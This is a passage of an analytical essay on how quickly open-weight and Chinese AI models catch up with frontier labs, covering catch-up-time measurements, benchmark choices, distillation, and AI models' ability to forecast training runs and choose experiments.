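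*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* agrees that data determines what models can do, but differs on how long a lead lasts. The essay calls distillation "the great equalizer," because rivals can use it on any model a company sells access to. Environments might then matter mainly to the first company to reach a capability, and the lasting advantage would come from models that companies never release. The essay leaves open whether this will hold for long tasks with many steps. A follower also wouldn't learn from distillation how to build the environments for the next capability.

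### What the technical reports leave out

Followers have published a lot about the machinery of agentic training but much less about the tasks. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash's parameters, but its account of the training omits the number of tasks, the mix of subjects, and how many GitHub stars a public software project needs before DeepSeek will build tasks from it. AgentENV includes no reinforcement learning code, according to codepointer.

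An outside programmer has turned the published *Kimi K3* report into code that can train a 20-million-parameter version on a laptop. The project doesn't cover training at cluster scale, so it can't show whether the report contains enough information to train the full model.

The K2-Horizon team published far more of its work. Its largest model ranked first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding tests when it was released in November 2026. A university team with enough computing power could therefore become good at agentic training within about two years after it became the dominant method.

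## Do measured catch-up times show resets?

Researchers measure catch-up lag as the time between a leading company's model first reaching a given benchmark score and a follower's model reaching it. Most studies use open-weight models to represent the followers. If each new paradigm renewed the tacit skill barrier, the lag should have lengthened after o1-preview appeared, and again once agentic training became dominant.

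Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from different tests and different rules for when a follower has caught up.

### Three eras with their own tests

Cloutier and colleagues used different tests for each of their three eras. The early tests covered school mathematics, trivia and short programs. The reasoning tests included the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The agentic tests covered command-line work, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. Within each era, they scaled the scores so that the best result was 100, then averaged them across tests. They then measured how long open models took to pass the era's first closed model, and concluded that this time halves with each era.

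The first interval runs from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo to July 23, 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which surpassed it. The research organization Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the interval is 19.7 months. The last column of the table shows each interval divided by the average time between the leading laboratories' releases in that era.

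| Era | Closed model | Open model that passed it | Months taken | Days between leading releases | Interval in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 19.7 | 213 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 | 3.7 |

Catch-up times do fall, but whether they halve depends on the start and end dates chosen. Counting from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, shortens the first interval to under 17 months. Llama 3.1 405B also may not have been the first open model to surpass GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek-V2 with matching the stronger GPT-4 around May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. With both changes, the first interval is about 14 months, and each later interval is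 30 to 45 percent shorter than the one before.

The followers didn't get faster if catch-up time is measured in the leaders' releases. In every era, the leaders released two to four models in the time it took an open model to match the first one. A company that releases a model every 51 days probably improves less with each release than one that waits 213 days, and a smaller improvement is easier to match.

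Followers also started the second era closer to the leader. Llama 2 was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo when Meta released it in July 2023, and open models closed that gap in about 12 months. The first version of R1 was 12.1 points behind in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed that gap in about four months. Both gaps closed at roughly 2.9 points a month. Points from different tests aren't really comparable, but the similar rates suggest that DeepSeek caught up faster because it had a smaller gap to close. That would fit erosion of the skill barrier, since DeepSeek could build on skill it already had.

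The best evidence in this study against a full reset is that catch-up time rose only slightly when followers had to match a reasoning model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, near the end of the first era, and DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of it 7.5 months later. Most of the fall in catch-up time from 19.7 months had therefore happened before the new paradigm. Matching o1-preview then took 8.5 months, only one month longer. If the new paradigm had fully restored the original barrier, matching o1-preview should have taken much longer, unless something else was speeding the followers up.

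The third era's catch-up time is harder to measure because its starting date is debatable. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues date the era from Opus 4.5 in November, which they say most experts regard as its start. By then, followers had been able to study a successful coding agent for six months. The result changes if the era starts with GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's general index and stayed ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and GLM-5.1 in early April. Kimi K2.6 passed it on April 20, after 8.4 months. The index doesn't test agents, so the comparison is rough, but that is about the same as the 8.5 months for o1-preview.

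### When has a follower caught up?

The 8.5-month catch-up time for o1-preview and the 4.3 months between its release and DeepSeek's release of R1 are both correct. They differ because they use different endpoints for catching up.

The shorter lag comes from a method that sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. On January 20, 2025, R1 reached several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to reach, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. For thresholds that R1 missed, the lag continues until a later open model reaches them. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured the time until an open model matched o1-preview's average across their reasoning tests, which happened when DeepSeek released an improved R1 on May 28.

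The choice matters because R1 beat o1's original score on the AIME but not on GPQA Diamond. A follower often matches the leader first on problems a program can check, like the AIME's, and only later on the average across benchmarks. For a study of tacit skill, the first crossing shows when a team had learned the basic method, while the average better indicates when its model was as good as the leader's overall.

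Epoch AI's estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. Its index combines many benchmarks into one score. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch plotted the best closed and open scores over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the lag in months. It counted an open model as caught up if the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. By this measure, the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

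A May 2026 analysis took the best open model on each day of the year and found the most recent date when the best closed model hadn't been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when the open model was required to have the higher score.

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so under the stricter rule it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score was 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule the two models could easily count as level. The looser rule gives shorter lags when the scores are more uncertain.

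The rise from 3.5 to four months is poor evidence that the gap grew, because it is well within the first estimate's margin of error and the two estimates used different calculations. But the October analysis offers some independent support for the idea that the gap reopens. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1-preview.

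### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. Both are harder when the benchmark's owner keeps the questions private.

An analysis from 2026 applied the ladder method to 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private, and found about 110 usable crossings. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis had weaknesses, because many of the older scores came from the developers, several of the private tests were only partly private, and an AI model made the initial decisions about which crossings to count.

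CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found an even bigger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

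CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a typical task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's.

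Most of that difference doesn't show up on the well-known tests. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 91 and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44, 60 and 78 percent. DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests. But GPQA also leaves less room than PortBench for strong models to differ, since a model can't score much above 96 percent on it.

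Hosting errors could make open models look worse than they are on some private tests. Owners of private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Such errors don't explain CAISI's finding, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score.

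The studies agree much better when they compare the same models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues matched the same two models using different tests. CAISI's estimated lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI also changed its tests between the two evaluations. The earlier evaluation included an abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent. That benchmark isn't among the tests listed in the later evaluation.

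Comparing results on short and long hacking tasks bears more directly on agentic skill. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 narrow tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, carried out on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

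If agentic training renewed the barrier, we would expect this kind of result, with followers further behind on long tasks than on short ones. But AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the agentic ability to carry out a long plan or because it lacks the hacking knowledge to break into the next machine.

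### Is the lag growing?

The ladder analysis found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and grew afterward, on both public and private tests, but Cloutier and colleagues found that catching up got faster. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, estimated that the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. AISI's hacking tests suggest that the lag has shortened. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026.

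The trends differ partly because the studies date their lags differently. Suppose a closed model sets a record in November 2025 and an open model matches it in June 2026. The lag is seven months, but a researcher could plot it in either month. The ladder analysis is backward-looking, so it would plot the lag in June and show how old a lead was when followers closed it. A forward-looking analysis would plot the lag in November and show how long a lead that began that month lasted.

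The forward-looking version is the one that would reveal a reset, because it can show how long a lead lasts when the leader gains it just after a change of paradigm. But it can't include leads that are still open, so recent leads look shorter than they are. Suppose a leader makes ten advances on one day, and followers match five of them after three months and the other five after a year. A researcher who checks after six months sees only the first five matches and reports an average of three months, although the true average is 7.5 months.

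The backward-looking version avoids this error but makes it harder to tell when a lead arose. A long lag recorded in 2026 might reflect a lead that closed laboratories gained in 2025. The growth in the lag since R1 could come from a barrier that agentic training raised in 2025, but it could just as well come from the rising cost of reinforcement learning after o1. R1 is also a favorable baseline for catch-up times, because DeepSeek had already worked on reinforcement learning.

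Lambert's figure of a steady six months comes from a chart of a third index, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. Lambert has doubts about such averages. For example, one popular programming benchmark draws almost three quarters of its tasks from a single software project. An average can also hide a very bad result on one test. Lambert suspects this index somewhat misrepresents the true frontier. He expects open models to stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public material and can check answers automatically.

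Measuring from release dates can also understate a lag. Epoch AI's 14-month lag for GPT-4 becomes about 21 months if measured from when OpenAI finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues discuss a more recent case, in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests 37 days after Fable 5's release. If Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it held the model for 114 days before release, and the lag was about five months. Moonshot may also have held K3 for a while before releasing it, which would shorten that estimate.

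### From a record low to talk of a wider gap

Kimi K3 prompted reports that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Axios contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

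A week after K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published joint tests of its hacking ability. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. K3 may therefore have led at web design while trailing badly at hacking in the same month, so neither result measures the lag for AI as a whole.

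In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen to a record low of about 3 percent, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, and it fell further after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article doesn't specify which tests Bloomberg used. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, when Bloomberg's figure was still much higher. The 3 percent figure is therefore a record low only by Bloomberg's measure.

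A percentage gap is also a poor measure of time. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 percent less than GPT-5.5, which came out five months later. On a test where the leaders have nearly perfect scores, a 3 percent gap could represent a much longer lag. Epoch AI's measurements from the autumn showed longer lags than the headlines suggested. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, includes a September lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on an index of hacking tests, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier.

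Meanwhile, frontier progress sped up. The best score on Epoch AI's general index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 11, or about 2.2 points a month since April. These rates are rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results. A follower that stays four months behind would trail by about four points at the earlier rate and about nine at the later one. Some people could therefore see a widening gap while others correctly reported an unchanged lag in months.

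The warnings in late November were about supplies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' defenses against distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, which could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those overseas chips entirely. A day later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast that the lag could reach nine months. The newest measured lag was shorter than that.

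That measurement comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. It counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Three months is at the low end of estimates since 2025. But the measurement is backward-looking, so it can't show how long Fable 5.2's lead will last. The November rule has also had little time to affect any model's training.

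### What the lags can show about skill

The tacit barrier is only one part of a measured lag. Roughly, and assuming the follower releases its model as soon as it is ready,

measured lag = delay from missing skill + delay from missing secrets + delay from missing resources + delay in deciding to start − time saved by using the leader's models − time the leader held its model back

Researchers can observe the left side and sometimes estimate the last term. A six-month lag could mean that a follower's engineers needed six months to learn the work, that they already knew how to do it but waited six months for chips, or that they would have needed a year without help from the leader's models.

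If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 in the spring of 2027, its measured lag will probably grow, even though its engineers will know at least as much as they did in October. A researcher who saw only the benchmark scores might mistake the longer lag for a new skill barrier. If a follower suddenly got more chips and its lag shrank, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the skill barrier had fallen.

Differences in resources could explain much of the lag. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Yet followers get high scores with far less computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, well within the margin of error. If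 algorithms improve threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, six months of progress would explain only about a 1.7-fold reduction in computing power.

Inexperienced teams waste computing power, so Moonshot's result suggests that its engineers were very capable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have trained for public tests or learned from stronger models' outputs.

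Raschka places Amazon's Ergo almost three months further behind than Moonshot's model, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centers and the American chip rules don't hold it back. A shortage of chips can't easily explain that gap, but a lack of skill could, as could a decision to build a cheaper model or to use the chips to serve customers. Like Meta's slow recovery after Llama 4, Ergo's lag shows that money isn't enough, but it doesn't show what else the company lacked.

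On public tests, open models matched the first reasoning model and the first widely accepted agentic model in less than nine months, compared with 14 to 20 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These lags would be much longer if new paradigms had returned the total delay to its original level. But the figures can't distinguish a barrier that is eroding from one that each new paradigm resets by a smaller amount, because the lag could fall over time in either case. Lags are longer on private tests and long tasks, so there may also be a barrier that public averages miss.

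The strongest reason to doubt even this limited conclusion is that some of the catch-up may rely on borrowed capability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, purchased training environments, returning employees and distillation. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, but the same division applies to skill. If distillation accounted for much of the catch-up, a new paradigm could have raised the tacit skill barrier considerably without lengthening the measured lag.

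## Can followers get the skill from AI models themselves?

A follower can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, or use the stronger model as a researcher. Distillation gives the follower some of the leader's capability even if its engineers don't know how the leader produced it. A model used as a researcher could supply part of the missing skill by choosing experiments and spotting training runs that are going wrong.

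### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, one model learns to match another's probabilities for every possible next token. A company can do this with its own models, as Moonshot did when its specialist models scored each token of the final model's attempts. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it writes, so to distill it they train their own models on its answers, as they would on an expert's demonstrations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" isn't an accurate name for this, but people still use it.

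Copying a stronger model can save a team a lot of work. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's outputs, and it scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, not far below R1's own 79.8. Reinforcement learning got the same model to only about 50 percent, even with the DAPO team's fixes. A team that copied R1 would therefore have ended up with a better model than the teams that learned to do the reinforcement learning themselves. It wouldn't have needed much data either, since about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1.

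A team that copied R1 by training on its answers wouldn't have learned how to prevent an entropy collapse or where to set the clipping limit, because the answers contain only finished reasoning, not the failed runs, the grader or the training settings behind it. The team would still have to learn those things to go beyond R1.

Smaller students also gain less. After distillation, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 69.7 percent on the AIME, the 7-billion version 55.5 percent, and the 1.5-billion version 28.9 percent.

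The amount of computing power distillation saves depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled Qwen models did as well as models pretrained with several times as much computing power, and on an easier mathematics test the saving was at least a hundredfold. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of tasks. That probably isn't enough to make up for the poorer laboratories' smaller budgets, because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, which could be one reason open models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

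Nobody outside the companies knows how much followers rely on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what it takes to distill R1. But the accusation comes from a competitor, and the estimate doesn't show how much the data improved MiniMax's models.

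Leading companies have tried to make copying harder. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, but O1 Replication Journey still used distillation to surpass o1-preview. A company can also sell its best model only to selected customers, or to nobody. The Business Times' source partly blamed such defenses for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If followers have depended mainly on distillation, stricter defenses should lengthen their lag over the next year, though the new American chip rule could also lengthen it.

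### Learning from its own attempts

Lambert argued in February 2026 that constant distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up, but seems less relevant now that models learn more from their own experience in reinforcement learning.

A distilled agent learns what a stronger model did in the situations that model encountered, but its own mistakes lead it into different ones. If it has a 1 percent chance at each step of ending up in a situation unlike anything in its training data, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 steps without doing so. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practice recovering from its own mistakes, but a follower then needs environments, graders and engineers who can keep a training run stable.

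Followers' spending supports Lambert's argument. Moonshot would have had little reason to run 51 million sandboxes for Kimi K3 if it could have gotten the same results by copying Claude.

Distillation can still make reinforcement learning easier to start. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a task, eight attempts will usually all fail, and GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. If training on a stronger model's solutions raises that chance to 20 percent, all eight fail only 17 percent of the time. Distillation may contribute less to an agent's final ability than it once did, but it can still save the follower a lot of computing.

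### Predicting how a training run will end

AI companies, including followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. An engineer who can tell early that a run is hopeless therefore saves a lot of money. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot such runs early.

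They distinguish three levels of knowing a training method: describing it, writing the code for it, and anticipating what it will do to a run. The third is the closest to tacit skill. Their benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs with public logs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 from users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20 percent of a run's curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code. It then predicts eight later points, and its score on a run is

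score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error from repeating the last value seen)

A score of 0 means doing no better than assuming the curve stays flat, and a score of 1 is perfect. The researchers combine runs by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios. They tested 11 language models against several statistical methods, including curve fitters that use only the numbers.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
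|---|---|---|
| Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward curves (reinforcement learning) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Hugging Face users' runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On loss curves, the difference between the best model and the curve fitter is within the margin of error. These curves are so smooth that a forecaster doesn't need to know much about training. Knowledge helped more with reinforcement learning, where giving Claude Opus 5 the settings, description and code raised its score from 0.33 to 0.43.

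None of the forecasters could reliably flag runs that were going to fail. In a test with 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones, the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best language model caught 36 percent of the failures, and a standard statistical method caught 41 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that what an engineer would check next may give better warning signs, such as the model's outputs and its gradients, which the training program uses to change the parameters.

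The models did much better when someone told them what had changed. The team trained 72 small models, changing the code of some of them after the first 20 percent of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46 percent of the time. But every change did harm, so a model could have gotten a perfect score by assuming any change is bad. The team repeated the test with some changes that helped, and the models got 36 and 35 of 36 pairs right. These changes had large effects, however, so the test doesn't show whether models can judge the small improvements that take up much of an engineer's time.

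### Noisy curves or missing knowledge?

The low scores on reinforcement learning could mean that people have written down less of the skill it requires, so the models had less to learn from. But the curves may also be noisier, because early in a run the reward can fluctuate by as much as it rises.

A later set of 129 runs helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues fitted the best smooth curve to each complete run. These curves scored only 0.91 on pretraining and 0.83 on reinforcement learning, because a smooth curve can't follow random jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given only the start of each run, scored 0.77 and 0.41. Its score was 0.36 lower on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, while the curves' score was only 0.08 lower. Random jumps therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference, and the harder problem is predicting where the reward will level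 off. However, the set included just 19 reinforcement learning runs.

That could reflect missing knowledge. The researchers note that reward curves and failures are among the results people write up least often. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on public logs. It matched the best language models at predicting loss curves, but its score on reinforcement learning fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as they increased the training data from 918 runs to 8,727. The drop may mean that the public record contains little useful experience with reinforcement learning, or it may have occurred because most of the added runs were pretraining runs, which could have taught the model to expect smooth curves.

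Another test suggests that the models do have some of the knowledge. The researchers showed the models two finished curves and two sets of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. Opus 5 was right 91 percent of the time for reinforcement learning and 78 percent for pretraining, though some of the pairs were easy because the runs differed in length.

It may also be impossible for even the most skilled forecaster to predict from the start of the log where a reward will level off. If experienced engineers did much better than the models on the same runs, that would be good evidence of uncodified skill. The comparison didn't include human engineers, so the low scores are only weak evidence of it.

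### The value of old logs

The models' forecasts improved when they were given similar past runs. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39 percent. Randomly chosen runs made almost no difference. A database of only 17 runs rarely contained one that was similar enough, so it cut the error by only about 10 percent, which could have been chance. Letting the models use Python and search the literature helped little and cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer.

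A company with thousands of well-documented runs can therefore give an AI model something like an engineer's experience. The leaders have the most runs at frontier scale, and they keep the logs private. Followers can use public logs, but these cover some kinds of training much better than others. They are most useful for pretraining, where followers need the least help. Two thirds of the benchmark's pretraining runs came from Marin, a project that runs its experiments in public. With fewer than 1,000 logged runs and about an hour on one chip, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model that matched Opus 5 on loss curves. They had much less success with reinforcement learning.

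AI may also be able to extract skill that experts can't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tutors who teach mathematics to young children. The researchers gave GPT-4o records of how experts and novices had responded to pupils' mistakes and asked it to write out the steps an expert follows. New tutors who read these steps came closer to the experts' level than those who read steps based on interviews with experts.

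Correcting a child's arithmetic is far simpler than training a frontier model. But if the method also works for engineers, a lab could turn its chat messages and experiment notes into guidance that its staff couldn't have written. New employees would learn faster, while outsiders would benefit only if they obtained the guidance or had good records of their own.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining, and kept them secret so that no model could have trained on them. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. This separated research judgment from programming ability. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI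 or Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The models had to compete with the best human attempt:

compute multiplier = computing power the expert needed ÷ computing power the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final results have improved much more slowly, and Opus 5.5's results were only about 14 percent better than the experts'.

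The followers' own models are weaker at research. GLM-5.3 had a multiplier of 0.59, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had one of 0.45. With multipliers doubling every three months, GLM-5.3 was about six months behind Opus 5.5, close to the lags on ordinary benchmarks. Moonshot's models have improved as quickly as the leaders': K3's multiplier was five times that of K2.5, released six months earlier.

The tasks left out some of the hardest parts of research. Each came with a reliable way to score progress, which researchers often have to build themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed this scoring method from four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models roughly halved, although with so few tasks this could have been chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature.

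The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

### Which side gains more?

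A follower that can buy access to Opus 5.5 doesn't have to rely on its own model. Opus 5.5 chooses experiments about four times as efficiently as GLM-5.3 and costs a few hundred dollars a project. That should lower the tacit barrier for any team that lacks experienced researchers. But the follower would have to send its research plans to a competitor, which could cut off its access at any time.

The leaders can use their best models before anyone else. Cloutier and colleagues supposed that Fable 5 was 114 days ahead of the best public model before its release. If research judgment doubles every three months, a model with that lead is about 2.4 times as efficient at choosing experiments. Leaders also have more chips, so they can let a model think for longer, which improves its judgment too. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest thinking-time setting and 1.29 at its highest. In April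 2026, Epoch AI thought AI's benefits to the leaders' research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

By November there was evidence that this had started at one company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If that is right, the redacted material contains algorithmic secrets rather than tacit skill, since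 rivals could benefit just from reading it. The redactions also make it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the gain depends on Anthropic's particular way of working.

Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Either the benefits appeared very quickly or the internal measure had missed them.

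If the two accounts are accurate, a strong model isn't enough to speed up research, because Google DeepMind has strong models and plenty of chips. Anthropic may have had better models for this kind of work, an advantage that would fade as rivals' models improved. Or it may have learned to use its models better, which would be a new form of the tacit barrier.

### The skill of managing AI researchers

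Automated research could renew the skill barrier if directing AI systems that do research takes skill that nobody has written down. It isn't a training paradigm in the usual sense, though, because the resulting models still go through pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study had to learn some of this skill. A monitoring program rejected about six of their proposed experiments per attempt, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. The experts' proposals were usually rejected because they were too vague for the coding agent to follow without making research decisions. But the experts' rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last 10 hours of chip time than in the first 10, so they learned much of what they needed within a single project.

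Some of the other lessons are easy to pass on. A small change to how the software reused earlier text reduced the cost of running the AI researcher about fivefold with no loss of performance. The coding agents sometimes stopped before finishing a task, so the team wrote software to restart them.

Deciding which results to trust is harder. The best human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check its results. Someone managing AI researchers therefore has to notice when an apparent discovery is only noise. Experienced engineers at an established rival already know how to do this, so *s*, the share of old skill that carries over in the earlier formula, may be high.

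That conclusion is best supported for small projects. Each attempt in the study used one coding agent and one chip, so the study didn't measure how much harder it is to direct thousands of agents on a large cluster. The companies with the most chips will get the most practice at directing agents on that scale.

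## How long would a lead last under each pattern?

Measured lags can't directly show how long a lead in skill alone would last, but a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what each pattern implies.

### Decay and renewal

Let the delay be the number of months for which the tacit barrier keeps followers from matching an advance that the leader makes at a given time. The training paradigm changes every *τ* months, and each change adds *S* months to the delay. Between changes, engineers publish recipes, build tools and switch employers, so the delay decays at a steady monthly rate, *δ*.

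After several changes the delay settles into a repeating cycle. By the end of a cycle it has fallen to e^(−δτ) times its peak, and the next change adds *S* and restores the peak. This gives

peak delay = *S* ÷ (1 − e^(−δτ))

The delay must also fall by exactly *S* over the cycle. Since it falls by *δ* times its current size each month,

average delay = *S* ÷ (*δ* × *τ*)

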